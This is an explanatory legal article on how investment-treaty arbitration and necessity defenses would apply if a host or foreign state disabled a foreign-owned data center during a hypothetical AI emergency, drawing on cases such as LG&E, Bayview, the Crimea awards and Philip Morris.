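# Investment-treaty claims and necessity defenses after a state disables foreign-owned data centers

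## What is an investment treaty, and why would disabling a data center lead to a claim?

An investment treaty is an agreement in which states promise certain treatment to one another's investors. The most common form is the bilateral investment treaty (BIT), signed between two states. If one state breaks its promises, a BIT usually allows the injured investor to sue it directly, before arbitrators rather than in the state's own courts. Germany and Pakistan signed the first BIT in 1959. Foreign companies have since brought treaty claims over canceled concessions, refused permits, nationalized oil fields and emergency economic laws.

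A similar claim could follow if a government disabled a foreign company's data center during an AI emergency, meaning that the government believes an AI system running on the servers threatens grave harm and must be stopped quickly. Disabling can mean cutting the site's power or network, seizing it, or wiping or destroying its machines. The company would ask for compensation. The government would probably answer that it acted out of necessity, and much of the dispute would be about what international law requires of a state that makes this defense.

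### Who promises what to whom

LG&E v. Argentina, one of the arbitrations over Argentina's economic crisis of 2001–2002, illustrates the usual arrangement. LG&E, an energy group from Kentucky, held shares in three Argentine gas distributors. The United States and Argentina had signed a BIT in November 1991, and it entered into force in October 1994, according to the *Decision on Liability* (2006) from ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration center. The United States was the home state, whose nationality the investor held, and Argentina was the host state, where the investment was located. Each state owed the treaty's promises to investors from the other.

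Most BITs contain the same core promises. The host state must not expropriate an investment without compensation, and expropriation includes measures that destroy substantially all of an investment's value even if the owner keeps title. The state must also give investors fair and equitable treatment, which protects them from arbitrary, unfair or disproportionate conduct. It must provide full protection and security, which means taking reasonable care to protect the investment from harm, including harm by third parties. The investor usually makes no promises in the treaty, and it does not need a contract with the host state to sue.

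That right to sue makes these treaties unusual. *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration* (Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi, 2026) describes it as a direct right of action against a foreign government in a neutral forum. Without a treaty, a company that loses property abroad depends on the local courts or on its home government's willingness to take up the matter. But the right depends on the investor's nationality, so if a host state shuts down two neighboring data centers under the same order, one owner may have a treaty claim and the other none, because only one of their home states has a treaty with the host state.

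UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, counted at least 2,661 investment agreements in force at the end of 2025 (*World Investment Report 2026*, 2026). These include BITs and broader economic agreements with investment provisions. By then, states had concluded 3,369 such agreements, 2,865 of them BITs, and had terminated at least 600. Investors had brought 1,463 known cases, including 56 new ones in 2025.

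Most of those cases rest on older agreements, which are much less likely to contain an exception for essential security. UNCTAD found one in only 9 percent of agreements from before 2001, compared with 89 percent of those from 2021–2025. A company suing over a data center could therefore easily be relying on a treaty without such an exception, which would leave the host state to argue necessity under general international law. Newer agreements are also less likely to contain the traditional protections, which UNCTAD found in 62 percent of agreements signed since 2021, compared with 98 percent of those signed up to 2010.

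### Why data centers, and whether anyone has sued

Data centers accounted for more than 20 percent of global greenfield investment in 2025, according to an UNCTAD finding cited in *Artificial Intelligence Disputes in Investment Treaty Arbitrations* (Eftekhar, 2026). Greenfield investment means building new facilities abroad rather than buying existing companies.

UNCTAD's later figures for a wider category are consistent with that share. The category, AI infrastructure and AI-related technologies, includes cloud services and some AI-enabled software as well as data centers. It drew almost $350 billion of announced greenfield projects in 2025, about a quarter of the world total, up from less than $50 billion in 2020. American companies made almost half of these investments by value between 2020 and 2025, and the European Union received about 30 percent. These are announced investments, so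 some of the money will arrive years later or not at all. The figures also stop at 2025. In October 2026, UNCTAD (2026) reported that international investment had risen in the first half of the year while the number of new projects kept falling.

UNCTAD lists data center investments announced in 2025 of $40.6 billion by ByteDance in Brazil, $14.5 billion by Alphabet in India and $5.5 billion by Microsoft in the United Arab Emirates. With this much foreign investment in individual projects, a government order against a single site could lead to a claim as large as those brought over mines and power plants.

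There is no known arbitral award on a disabled AI data center. Lawyers expect disputes over data centers, but mostly of a more ordinary kind. *Data Centers in Dispute*, an overview by the law firm WilmerHale, covers host states that revoke permits after encouraging a project, or withdraw tax and energy incentives after the investor has committed its capital. The firm cites Chile, where environmental concerns led to the partial revocation of one data center's permits, and Spain, where cuts to renewable-energy subsidies prompted more than fifty treaty claims. Eftekhar discusses situations closer to an AI emergency, including the outright closure of data centers for environmental reasons and the blocking of AI platforms. He thinks treaty disputes over AI are very likely and may already exist. Neither he nor WilmerHale names a claim over a disabled AI data center.

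Lightfoot and colleagues found that technology companies have brought relatively few treaty claims. Several of the claims they reviewed challenged exclusions or bans imposed on national security grounds, and investors have won some of the concluded cases and lost others. The public record is also incomplete because some arbitrations stay confidential. For now, any view of how arbitrators would treat an AI emergency has to be inferred from other cases, mainly the Argentine ones and a handful about security measures against technology investors.

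### A two-billion-dollar example

Suppose a foreign company, the operator, owns a data center worth US$2 billion that earns US$40 million a month. On day 0 the host state cuts off the data center because of an AI emergency and destroys servers worth US$300 million. The danger ends on day 30, but service does not return until day 120.

The dates matter because the shutdown lasts longer than the reason for it. At US$40 million a month, the operator forgoes about US$40 million while the danger lasts and about US$120 million in the ninety days after it has passed. The host state can point to the AI system to explain the first month, but it needs another explanation for the next three, perhaps that inspectors had to confirm that the system was gone or that replacement servers were slow to arrive. The destroyed servers are a permanent loss, but they make up only 15 percent of the site's value,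 and the operator still has its building, its power connection and the rest of its machines.

In a second version of the example, with the same amounts and dates, another state disables the site without the host state's consent. It might do so remotely, through a cyber operation, or by force. The acting state, meaning the state that disables the data center, is then not the host state. This makes the operator's position much more complicated, because a BIT consists mainly of the host state's promises about investments in its own territory, and here the host state did not give the order.

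### How a case runs

An investor-state arbitration begins when the investor files a request. LG&E dated its request 21 December 2001. About two weeks later, Argentina adopted an emergency law that changed its currency and public-utility arrangements, and in January 2002 LG&E added a complaint about that law to its case. LG&E and Argentina each appointed one arbitrator, and ICSID's Secretary-General appointed the presiding arbitrator with both sides' agreement. The tribunal was complete in November 2002.

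A tribunal has to establish first that it has jurisdiction, the power to hear the case. The tribunal in LG&E applied four tests, which the ICSID decision sets out:

- The dispute had to be between a state that had joined the ICSID Convention and a national of another such state.
- It had to be a legal dispute arising directly from an investment.
- Both sides had to have consented in writing to ICSID arbitration.
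- The claim had to satisfy any other requirements of the Convention and the BIT, such as a waiting period before filing.

A company can meet the consent test without having signed anything with the state it sues. Argentina had consented in advance, in Article VII of the BIT, to arbitration with any qualifying American investor, and LG&E consented by filing its claim. The tribunal also accepted LG&E as an investor, although it acted through companies set up in Argentina and did not run the gas business itself. An operator that holds its data center through a local subsidiary would want to rely on the same reasoning.

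If the tribunal has jurisdiction, the investor must prove what the state did and show that this conduct breached a particular promise in the treaty. In the example, the operator might argue that destroying the servers was an expropriation and that the long delay after day 30 was unfair treatment. Proving one breach does not prove the other, so the operator could win on the delay and lose on the servers.

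The state may then raise a defense. Even if it accepts that it caused the harm, it can argue that the treaty permits such measures or that general international law excuses them. If the defense fails, the tribunal works out how much the breach cost the investor. Tribunals often decide these damages in a separate phase with its own experts and hearings.

A treaty claim can take years. The tribunal in LG&E upheld its jurisdiction in April 2004, heard the merits in January 2005 and issued its decision on liability in October 2006, nearly five years after the request, and it still had to decide damages. On that timetable, the data center in the example would have been back in service for more than four years before the operator learned whether the shutdown was lawful. In practice, a treaty claim is a way to recover money afterwards, and an operator that wants its power back within days has to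 go to the local courts or negotiate.

An investor that wins can enforce the award abroad. States that belong to the ICSID Convention must enforce the payment ordered in an ICSID award as if their own courts had ordered it in a final judgment. Other awards generally go through a recognition procedure under the New York Convention, a separate arbitration treaty.

The losing side in an ICSID case can ask for annulment. A new three-member committee then reviews the award on five narrow grounds: improper constitution of the tribunal, a manifest excess of powers, corruption of an arbitrator, a serious departure from a fundamental rule of procedure, and a failure to state reasons. An ordinary mistake of law is not a ground for annulment. The committee can annul all or part of the award but, unlike an appeals court, it cannot replace the tribunal's decision with its own. A party that still wants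 a decision has to start again before a new tribunal. In cases outside ICSID, a party challenges the award in national courts instead, usually those of the place of arbitration.

### Necessity under general law and under the treaty

A state that disables a data center in an emergency may have two separate defenses. One comes from customary international law, the rules that states follow because they regard them as binding, whether or not a treaty repeats them. The usual statement of this defense is Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts and tribunals treat Article 25 as a reliable account of customary law.

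The drafters wrote the rule as a prohibition, so a state may not plead necessity unless it meets four conditions.

1. The state acted to safeguard an essential interest. The Commission drew up no list of such interests, and they can go beyond the state's own survival to matters such as the safety of its population.
2. A "grave and imminent peril" threatened that interest. Serious harm that might happen at some uncertain time is not enough.
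3. The act was "the only way" to safeguard the interest. If another lawful course was available, the plea fails, even if that course was slower or more expensive.
4. The act did not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation was owed, or of the international community as a whole.

Even a state that meets all four conditions cannot plead necessity in two situations. The first is when the obligation excludes the plea, either expressly or because the states wrote the rule for the kind of emergency that has arisen. The second is when the state contributed to the situation. In its commentary, the Commission explained that the contribution must be substantial, since it is hard for any government to avoid playing some small part in the background to a crisis. In the data center example, this second exclusion could apply if the host state had itself commissioned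 the dangerous AI system or had ignored warnings about it for months.

The other defense exists only where the two states wrote it into their treaty. An essential security clause, also called a non-precluded measures clause, reserves the right to take certain protective measures. The best-known example is Article XI of the US–Argentina BIT. Under it, the treaty "shall not preclude" either party from applying "measures necessary for the maintenance of public order" or for "the protection of its own essential security interests". It also covers measures that a state must take to maintain or restore international peace or security. Some other treaties leave the judgment of necessity to the state itself by including the words "it considers necessary", but Article XI does not contain those words.

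A measure that falls within a treaty clause arguably does not breach the treaty, whereas the customary necessity defense excuses a breach. The two may also differ in how much the state must prove. Article XI does not contain the words "only way" or bar a state that contributed to its own emergency from relying on it, and the tribunals that heard the claims over Argentina's crisis disagreed about whether to read those conditions into it.

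## Which state can the operator sue, and does it have a protected investment?

An operator can bring a treaty claim only against a state that promised to protect its investment. To establish jurisdiction, the operator must show that a treaty applies between its home state and the state it is suing, that it qualifies as an investor, that it has an investment, and that the investment is in the territory of the state it is suing. A foreign company that owns a data center should pass these tests if the host state disables the site. If another state disables it from abroad, a claim against that state will probably fail because the data center is outside its territory.

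### The treaty and the investor

The treaty must be in force or still protect investments made before it ended. Many treaties include a sunset clause that continues this protection. For example, Ukraine moved to withdraw from its BIT with Russia with effect from 2025, but a sunset clause extends protection for earlier investments by ten years.

A company's nationality usually depends on where it is incorporated. Large groups often own a data center through a chain of companies in different countries. Most investment treaties cover shares in a local company even if the investor holds them through subsidiaries elsewhere, according to *Server wars*, a guide to data center disputes by the law firm White & Case. A group can therefore set up a holding company in a country that has a suitable treaty with the host state, but the firm warns that the group must finish this restructuring before problems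 with that state begin.

The tobacco company Philip Morris restructured too late to gain treaty protection. In April 2010 Australia announced that it would require plain packaging for cigarettes. In February 2011 Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company, which then sued under the treaty between Australia and Hong Kong. In December 2015 the tribunal refused to hear the claim. It accepted that a company may restructure to gain treaty protection, but held that doing so is an abuse of rights once there is a reasonable prospect of the particular dispute. It found that Philip Morris had restructured after that point, mainly to bring this claim.

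An AI emergency may arise with little warning, which would help an operator that had restructured a year earlier. The operator's position would probably be weaker if, before it restructured, the government had threatened to cut the site's power or opened an investigation into the AI system running there.

Even if a holding company was in place early enough, a denial-of-benefits clause may still let the host state refuse it protection if it has no substantial business in its supposed home state and its real owners come from somewhere else. Article I(2) of the US–Argentina BIT is one example. Tribunals disagree about when a state must invoke such a clause. In Plama v. Bulgaria (2005), the tribunal held that a denial applies only from then on, while the tribunal in Guaracachi v. Bolivia (2014) let the state invoke the clause after the investor had filed its claim. A government that shuts down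 a data center in a hurry is unlikely to have studied the ownership chain first, so a shell company's right to sue could depend on which view the arbitrators take.

### What counts as an investment

The ICSID Convention does not define "investment", and the best-known attempt to define it comes from Salini v. Morocco (2001). Two Italian construction companies had built a stretch of highway in Morocco and were in dispute with the state over payment. The tribunal had to decide whether their construction contract was an investment or just a commercial deal. It looked for a contribution of money or other assets, a certain duration, an element of risk, and a contribution to the host state's economic development, and found all four.

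Tribunals still use these Salini criteria, although they disagree about whether an investment must meet every one. Lightfoot and colleagues found that tribunals in cases outside ICSID tend to ask only about contribution, duration and risk. The asset must also fit the treaty's definition. Many treaties cover "every kind of asset" and then give examples, but some, such as the Canada–Peru and Mexico–China BITs, contain a closed list.

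The owner of the building has the easiest case. It has put US$2 billion into a physical site that it expects to run for years, at its own risk, and investment treaties have always covered property such as land and machinery. In *Cybersecurity and the Protection of Digital Assets*, Chaisse and Bauer say they think traditional definitions of investment are likely to include fiber-optic cables and internet exchange points too.

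A tenant that leases a hall in the data center and fills it with its own servers may also qualify. The 2008 treaty between the United States and Rwanda lists leases, licenses, and other tangible and intangible property as forms that an investment may take. The lease must still have the characteristics of an investment, such as a commitment of capital or the assumption of risk. A ten-year lease with expensive equipment would seem to meet that test. A company that rents someone else's machines by the month looks more like a customer than an investor.

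If the US$300 million of destroyed servers in the example belonged to tenants, the building's owner could not recover the servers' value. Each tenant would have to claim under a treaty that covers it, and the host state might face several arbitrations over one shutdown.

#### AI models and data

An AI developer that runs its model in the data center but owns neither the building nor the servers is less certain to have a protected investment. It might argue that its contract with the operator, or the model itself, is its investment. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in International Investment Law* (McLaughlin, 2022) argues that AI systems can be protected investments because they can qualify for copyright, patents or trade secret protection. Tribunals have consistently accepted that intellectual property can be an investment. But the right usually has to exist under domestic law first,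 and countries differ in what they protect.

Trade secret law looks like the best fit for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. Under the EU directive that McLaughlin cites, information is a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer could argue that closely guarded weights meet all three conditions, but not weights it has published. Copyright seems a weaker basis, since many countries require a human author and an automated training process produces the weights. No known award has decided the point.

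No published award has decided whether data is an investment, and scholars are divided. According to McLaughlin, Horváth and Klinkmüller argue that raw data fails the Salini criteria because it involves no risk, has no meaningful duration and adds nothing to economic development. Mitchell and Hepburn doubt that data alone is an investment, but think a business relying heavily on cross-border data transfers might readily satisfy the ICSID requirements. McLaughlin himself considers the treaty wording "every kind of asset" a notably low threshold.

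An operator may be able to avoid this argument by presenting the building, servers, customer contracts and stored data as one investment, because tribunals often look at a business as a whole instead of testing each asset separately. A developer whose only assets in the country are files on rented machines has no larger investment to include them in.

#### Illegal investments

An operator can also lose its protection through its own illegal conduct. Many treaties cover only investments made in accordance with the host state's law, and tribunals have sometimes applied a similar rule where the treaty doesn't contain one. In Everest Estate v. Russia, Ukrainian investors won an award over real estate in Crimea. A Dutch appeal court refused to annul the award, but the Dutch Supreme Court overturned that decision in December 2024 because the lower court had not properly considered Russia's evidence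 of illegality in the investments, according to *Jurisdiction Ratione Loci*, an article on the Crimea arbitrations.

The effect of an operator's illegal conduct depends on when it occurred. An operator that bribed an official for its building permit may have no protected investment. If it obtained the site lawfully and later trained a dangerous AI system in breach of local safety rules, a tribunal would probably still hear its claim. The tribunal in Fraport v. Philippines (2007) drew this distinction, though a committee later annulled the award on a procedural ground. The tribunal reasoned that breaking the law while running an investment may give the state a defense on the merits but does not remove jurisdiction. A host state in an AI emergency would therefore use the safety breach mainly to justify the shutdown.

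### Where the investment is

Most treaties protect an investment only if it is in the territory of the state that the investor is suing. This requirement is easy to apply to a building or a rack of servers. It is harder to apply to a company that does business in the country mainly over the internet, and tribunals have decided such cases on their particular facts.

Lightfoot and colleagues compare several of these decisions. In SGS v. Philippines, a Swiss inspection company performed most of its services outside the Philippines, but its local office, which employed several people and coordinated much of the work, was a sufficient connection. In Société Générale v. Dominican Republic, loans counted as investments in the Dominican Republic although the bank had paid out the money from France. In Apotex v. United States, the tribunal regarded a Canadian drug maker's sales to the United States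 as ordinary cross-border trade rather than an investment. The company had prepared its products in Canada to meet American rules.

An AI developer with a local subsidiary, local customers and its own servers is therefore in a much better position than one whose model ran in the country only because a cloud company had spare capacity there. The second developer may look like a trader that bought computing power from abroad.

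If the host state orders the shutdown, these are the main obstacles to getting a hearing, and the data center's owner should be able to overcome them. The territory requirement is much harder to meet when someone else gives the order.

### When another state disables the site

In the second version of the example, the acting state disables the data center without the host state's consent. The operator's home state may well have a BIT with the acting state, but the data center is not in the acting state's territory.

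In 2007, the tribunal in Bayview v. Mexico applied this rule strictly. UNCTAD's *Bayview v. Mexico* lists forty-six American claimants, including seventeen irrigation districts, with rights to water from the Rio Grande. They accused Mexico of capturing and diverting water that a 1944 treaty had allotted to the United States. The water was in Mexico at the time, but the farms and irrigation works that depended on it were in Texas.

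The claimants sued under NAFTA, the former trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada. They argued that it was enough for a Mexican measure to have harmed an American investor, because NAFTA's articles on national treatment and minimum treatment, unlike its expropriation article, did not mention investments in the territory of another party. They also argued that they owned the water while it was still in Mexico, which would have given them an investment there.

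The tribunal rejected both arguments and found that it had no jurisdiction. It held that NAFTA's investment chapter protected foreign investors, and the claimants were domestic investors in Texas. If harm across a border were enough, every business owner in one NAFTA country could sue another NAFTA country over any measure that affected a business at home. The tribunal would have expected clear evidence that the three states intended this, but all three had said they did not. The claimants' water rights came from Texas and entitled them to take water only once it had reached the river, so they owned nothing in Mexico.

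Unlike the Texas farmers, the operator in the example has invested abroad, but its investment is in the host state. The tribunal in Bayview required an investment in the territory of the state whose measures the investor was challenging, and the US–Rwanda treaty contains the same limit in its definition of a covered investment. Under treaties like these, the operator would have no claim against the acting state for the loss of its data center.

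The Bayview tribunal held that depending on supplies from another country does not make a company an investor there. An AI developer that depends on computing power from a foreign data center could face the same objection, even if it sued the host state.

The acting state might disable a foreign data center through a company in its own territory. For example, the operator might run its data centers around the world from a control center in the acting state, and the government there might order the control center to switch off the foreign site. The operator would then have an investment in the acting state, and the order would apply directly to that investment. The operator could argue that unfair treatment of the control center caused its losses abroad. No known award deals with such facts, and a tribunal might compensate only the harm to the control center.

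An operator cannot use an investment treaty to sue its home state, because these treaties protect foreign investors. An American company, for example, could not bring a treaty claim against the United States for shutting down the company's data center in Asia.

#### The Crimea awards

Russia's occupation and annexation of Crimea in 2014 led to the main exception. Ukrainian companies lost petrol stations, bank branches, an airport terminal and energy assets, and sued Russia under the two countries' 1998 bilateral investment treaty, which covers investments by one country's investors in the other's territory. Under international law Crimea still belonged to Ukraine, so the claims appeared to concern Ukrainian investments in Ukraine.

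Investors had brought at least eleven such cases by July 2025, according to *Jurisdiction Ratione Loci*. In every award made public, the tribunal held that "territory" meant the area over which a state exercised jurisdiction or control, lawfully or not. National courts reviewed the awards in seven cases and agreed on this point each time.

The tribunals based this result partly on the treaty's wording. Ukraine's investment treaties normally mentioned sovereignty when defining territory, but this BIT did not. It contained the phrase "in conformity with international law", which might have excluded land that Russia had taken illegally, but several tribunals concluded that the phrase applied only to the maritime zones mentioned just before it. They also noted that the treaty generally used "territory" in connection with a state's power to make and enforce laws, which Russia was exercising in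 Crimea.

Tribunals also relied on good faith. Russia claimed Crimea as part of its territory, and at least five tribunals refused to let it deny the obligations that came with that claim. They disagreed about what had created those obligations. The Stabil and Ukrnafta tribunals relied on Russia's public declaration that Crimea was Russian, while the Naftogaz and Everest Estate tribunals thought the occupation was enough by itself.

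Maja Stanivuković, an arbitrator in Naftogaz, dissented on the ground that territory in international law means sovereign territory. She also argued that the treaty was never meant to protect the assets, which had begun as domestic investments. Russia objected in the Swiss courts that a ruling on the claims amounted to a ruling on the status of Crimea. Swissinfo's *Swiss court orders Russia to pay damages to Ukrainian firms* reported that the Swiss Federal Court rejected Russia's appeals against awards to twelve Ukrainian firms.

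An operator would struggle to extend these decisions to a remote shutdown. A state that wipes servers through a cyber operation controls some machines for a few hours or days, but it does not govern the land they stand on, make laws there or claim the area as its own. The tribunal in PrivatBank, another Crimea case, asked whether Russia had become responsible for the area's international relations, and a state that broke into a computer network would not meet that test. A state that carried out a missile strike, like those on Amazon data centers in 2026, or a short commando raid would probably not meet it either.

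The operator's argument would be stronger if the acting state sent troops and held and administered the surrounding district until day 120. It could then rely on the Naftogaz and Everest Estate awards, which did not depend on any declaration of annexation. But much would depend on how the particular treaty defines territory. Even *Jurisdiction Ratione Loci*, which largely defends the awards, concludes that the facts were too unusual to support a general rule.

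An investor that wins such a case may also collect nothing. The awards against Russia include more than US$5 billion for the energy group Naftogaz and about US$1.1 billion for the state savings bank Oschadbank, but Russia is not known to have paid any compensation, according to Global Arbitration News' *Crimea Arbitration Awards and the Complex Path to Enforcement in U.S. Courts* (2026). In February 2026 a US appeals court rejected Russia's jurisdictional objections to enforcing two of the awards, but the investors would still need to find Russian state property that US law allows them to seize.

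### When the host state consents, helps or stands by

A claim against the acting state will usually fail, so the operator has good reason to look at what the host state did. The two governments may have cooperated. The host state might have lacked the technical skill to stop the AI system and asked an ally to do it, or it might have agreed not to interfere.

Under international law, a state is responsible only for conduct that counts as its own. The usual rules for deciding this, known as rules of attribution, are in the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. A state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, which include ministries, regulators, courts, the police and the army. It is also responsible for the conduct of private bodies that exercise governmental authority under its law, and of people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control.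 If a minister orders a private grid company to cut the data center's power, the host state is responsible for the cut. If the company disconnects the site on its own initiative to protect the grid, the operator will find it harder to show that the state is responsible.

Attribution can extend to irregular forces. The tribunal in Stabil held Russia responsible for the acts of paramilitaries who had helped seize petrol stations in Crimea.

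The conduct of foreign officials counts as the host state's own if their government has placed them at the host state's disposal and they are exercising the host state's governmental authority. Operating in the host state's territory is not enough. An allied cyber team that worked under the orders of the host state's security ministry could meet this test, but one that took its orders from its own government would not.

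Even then, the operator can complain about the host state's own part in the operation. Giving permission, handing over network access, closing the airspace and ordering staff to leave the building are all acts of the host government. The operator would argue that these acts together breached the treaty because the host state knew what they would lead to.

The host state could not use its own consent as a defense to the operator's claim. Consent can excuse the acting state for entering the host state's territory or networks, because the host state is entitled to allow that. But the host state made its promises in the BIT to the operator's home state, and it cannot release itself from them by giving the acting state permission.

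If the host state stood by, the operator would have to rely on the treaty's promise of full protection and security. Lightfoot and colleagues think this promise could apply to a state that fails to take reasonable measures against a cyberattack on a foreign technology company. It would not make the host state liable for every loss. The claim would be stronger if the government had received a warning two days earlier and told nobody than if it learned of a remote attack only after the servers had gone blank, when it could hardly have prevented it. The operator might also have a claim about the later delay, if the host state had the power to let the site reopen after day 30 and did nothing until day 120.

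The operator's position therefore depends heavily on evidence about the relationship between the two governments, and much of that evidence is likely to be secret. Proof that the host state gave permission, even in a single telephone call, could give the operator a plausible claim against the host state where it previously had only a hopeless one against the acting state.

### When no treaty applies

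An operator not covered by an investment treaty can go to the host state's courts, or may be able to bring arbitration under a contract with the government. Some states also offer arbitration to foreign investors in their domestic investment laws. Suing the state that disabled the data centers in another country's courts is much less promising, because states are generally immune from suits over military and security operations.

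The remaining option is diplomatic protection, in which the home state brings its company's complaint as its own claim. The Bayview tribunal hinted at this option when it noted that the United States could raise the diversion of water with Mexico under the 1944 treaty.

Before its home state can exercise diplomatic protection, a company must normally have tried the courts of the state that injured it, unless they offer no realistic remedy. The company must also have the home state's nationality. In Barcelona Traction (1970), the International Court of Justice held that Belgium could not claim for Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company, because the injury was to the company itself. A home state could face the same problem if its nationals owned the data center through a company incorporated elsewhere, even though an investment treaty might let those shareholders sue.

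The ELSI case shows how such a claim might go. In 1968 the mayor of Palermo requisitioned an electronics factory that the American company Raytheon owned and had planned to close. The United States took Italy to the International Court of Justice under a 1948 treaty of friendship. The court agreed to hear the case, but in 1989 it found that Italy had not breached the treaty.

To bring a claim against a foreign acting state, the home state must also identify an obligation that the acting state owed to it. Sending a cyber team or a missile into the host state may violate the host state's sovereignty, but the claim for that violation belongs to the host state, which could demand compensation and decide whether to pass any of it on to the operator.

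The operator has little control over a claim that depends on its home state. That state can refuse to take up the claim, drop it or trade it for something else. The International Court of Justice can hear the case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. If the acting state is a close ally that says it prevented a disaster, the home state may prefer not to seek compensation.

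## Which treaty promises could the shutdown break?

A state needs a defense only if it has broken a promise. In its ICSID decision, the LG&E tribunal therefore first compared Argentina's conduct with each promise in the US–Argentina BIT. It found that the state had broken some and kept others, and only then considered Argentina's necessity defense.

The host state will first want to show that its safety measure did not breach the treaty, because this is usually easier than meeting the conditions of customary necessity. The operator will plead every treaty promise that might apply. If the host state itself ordered the shutdown, these will probably be the promises on expropriation, fair and equitable treatment, full protection and security, and discrimination.

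### Expropriation

Investment treaties allow a state to take property under certain conditions. Under Article IV of the US–Argentina BIT, an expropriation must serve a public purpose, be non-discriminatory, follow due process, and come with "prompt, adequate and effective compensation". A state that expropriates must therefore pay even if it had a good reason to act.

In a direct expropriation, the state takes the property for itself. Lightfoot and colleagues give the example of Sedelmayer v. Russia, in which a presidential decree transferred a building from a joint venture to a government department. The case would be similar if a government took over the data center by decree and kept it. But a government in an AI emergency mainly wants to stop the AI system and may have no use for the building. The operator would more likely have to prove an indirect expropriation, in which the operator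 remains the owner but the investment loses substantially all of its value.

The LG&E tribunal weighed the interference with the investor's ownership against the state's power to make policy. It judged the interference by its severity and duration. Many earlier tribunals had refused compensation unless the measure affected all or almost all of the investment's value, and a business that kept operating at a lower profit did not qualify. The loss also generally had to be permanent.

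LG&E argued that its shareholdings had lost more than 90 percent of their value because Argentina had abandoned its guarantees on gas tariffs. The tribunal still found no expropriation, because the value of the underlying assets had recovered since the crisis, LG&E had kept its shares, and it had as much say as before in how the gas companies were run day to day.

The operator in the example would find this test even harder to meet. Its lost revenue of US$160 million and the destroyed servers total US$460 million, or 23 percent of the site's value, and the data center is running again on day 120.

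Tribunals have not set a number of months after which a temporary loss becomes an expropriation. In Wena Hotels v. Egypt (2000), a state-owned company seized two hotels from a British investor and held them for about a year, and the tribunal found an expropriation. In S.D. Myers v. Canada (2000), Canada closed its border to exports of hazardous waste for more than a year, which stopped an American company's business there. That tribunal found no expropriation, partly because the closure was temporary. The kind of interference probably mattered as much as its length. If officials threw out the operator's staff and occupied the site for a year, the case would be close to Wena, while a four-month power cut looks more like S.D. Myers.

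The LG&E tribunal left room for an exception in which a temporary measure might be an expropriation, if the investment's success depended on certain activities happening at specific times. The operator could rely on this exception if its main customers had the right to leave after a long outage and all of them had done so by day 120. It would have to show that the reopened site was worth very little without them.

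#### The destroyed servers

The loss of the servers is permanent, so the dispute would be about whether they are a large enough part of the investment. A similar question arose in Philip Morris v. Uruguay (2016), after Uruguay allowed only one variant of each cigarette brand. Philip Morris argued that the rule had destroyed seven of its thirteen variants and that each variant was an investment in its own right.

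Uruguay responded with an analogy to an investor who owns thirteen buildings. It argued that a state that seizes one of them has expropriated that building, but that if a general safety rule closes seven because of asbestos, a tribunal should look at the effect on the whole investment. According to the ICSID award, the tribunal thought the right approach depended on the facts. It considered the Uruguayan business as a whole because the rule had affected all of it, and found no expropriation because the business remained profitable.

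The host state would therefore compare the servers with the entire US$2 billion site. The operator could cite Chemtura v. Canada (2010), in which the tribunal refused to set a percentage because a state might completely take one building or line of business that was only part of an investor's holdings, making a percentage of the total misleading.

A tenant that owned only the destroyed servers in the country would not have this problem, because it would have lost its entire investment. The same might be true of an AI developer if the government wiped the only copy of its model. Against such claimants, the host state would need to show that the measure was legitimate regulation.

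### When a safety order is not an expropriation

Under the police powers principle, genuine, non-discriminatory regulation for public welfare is not expropriation, even if it costs an investor a great deal. The Philip Morris tribunal cited an early example, the Bischoff case of 1903, in which a claims commission held that there could be no liability for "the reasonable exercise of police powers" during an epidemic.

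Methanex, a Canadian company that sold methanol, challenged a California ban on MTBE, a gasoline additive made from methanol. The tribunal in *Methanex v. US, Final Award* (2005) held that a non-discriminatory regulation that serves a public purpose and follows due process is not an expropriation unless the government had specifically promised the investor not to regulate in that way. Methanex had received no such promise, and it knew when it entered the market that the authorities there often restricted chemicals.

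California had acted after legislation, a scientific study and public hearings. A government that cuts off a data center within hours will have no such record, so the host state may prefer to rely on Saluka v. Czech Republic (2006), which concerned a bank in crisis. Saluka, a Dutch company, held a controlling block of shares in the bank IPB, according to UNCTAD's *Saluka v. Czech Republic*. According to a case report in Transnational Dispute Management, IPB went into forced administration on 16 June 2000 after a run on the bank, and armed police entered its headquarters and removed the managers. Three days later, its business went to another bank, ČSOB. A parliamentary commission later found that the authorities had acted unlawfully.

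The Saluka tribunal nevertheless found no expropriation. It held that states need not compensate investors for "bona fide regulations that are aimed to the general welfare" if they adopt them without discrimination and in the normal exercise of their regulatory powers. The precedent is particularly useful to the host state because Saluka had lost its investment.

In Chemtura and Philip Morris, by contrast, the tribunals had already found the loss too small, and they cited police powers as an additional reason to reject the claims. Chemtura's case concerned Canada's withdrawal of lindane, an insecticide that accounted for about a tenth of the company's Canadian sales. The tribunal found that the pesticide regulator had acted within its mandate, without discrimination, and because of growing awareness of lindane's dangers. Chemtura had claimed about US$78.6 million. It recovered nothing and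 had to pay the costs of the arbitration and half of Canada's legal fees, according to Global Affairs Canada's *NAFTA*.

The Philip Morris tribunal set out the conditions more fully. The state must act in good faith to protect public welfare, and the measure must be non-discriminatory and proportionate. IISD's *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* reports that the tribunal rejected all of the company's claims and ordered it to pay US$7 million toward Uruguay's legal expenses. Uruguay's rules had to be aimed at reducing smoking and capable of contributing to that aim, but Uruguay did not have to prove how much each rule had reduced it. On this reasoning, the host state in the example would not have to prove that its order had by itself prevented a disaster.

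#### The limits of police powers

Philip Morris objected that the treaty required every expropriation to serve a public purpose and to be compensated. If a public purpose could remove the duty to pay, the compensation requirement would mean little. The tribunal answered that it had to read the treaty in light of customary international law, which includes the police powers principle.

The case for compensation is stronger when a state takes property outright. In Santa Elena v. Costa Rica (2000), the state had expropriated land for a nature reserve, and the tribunal held that the environmental purpose did not affect the duty to pay. A government that kept the data center for its own use after the danger had passed would face the same argument.

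A measure can also be excessive. In Tecmed v. Mexico (2003), the tribunal accepted that states may regulate without paying compensation, but found that Mexico had expropriated a hazardous-waste landfill by refusing to renew its permit. The operator's violations had been minor, and the authorities had been responding mainly to local opposition rather than to a serious and urgent danger.

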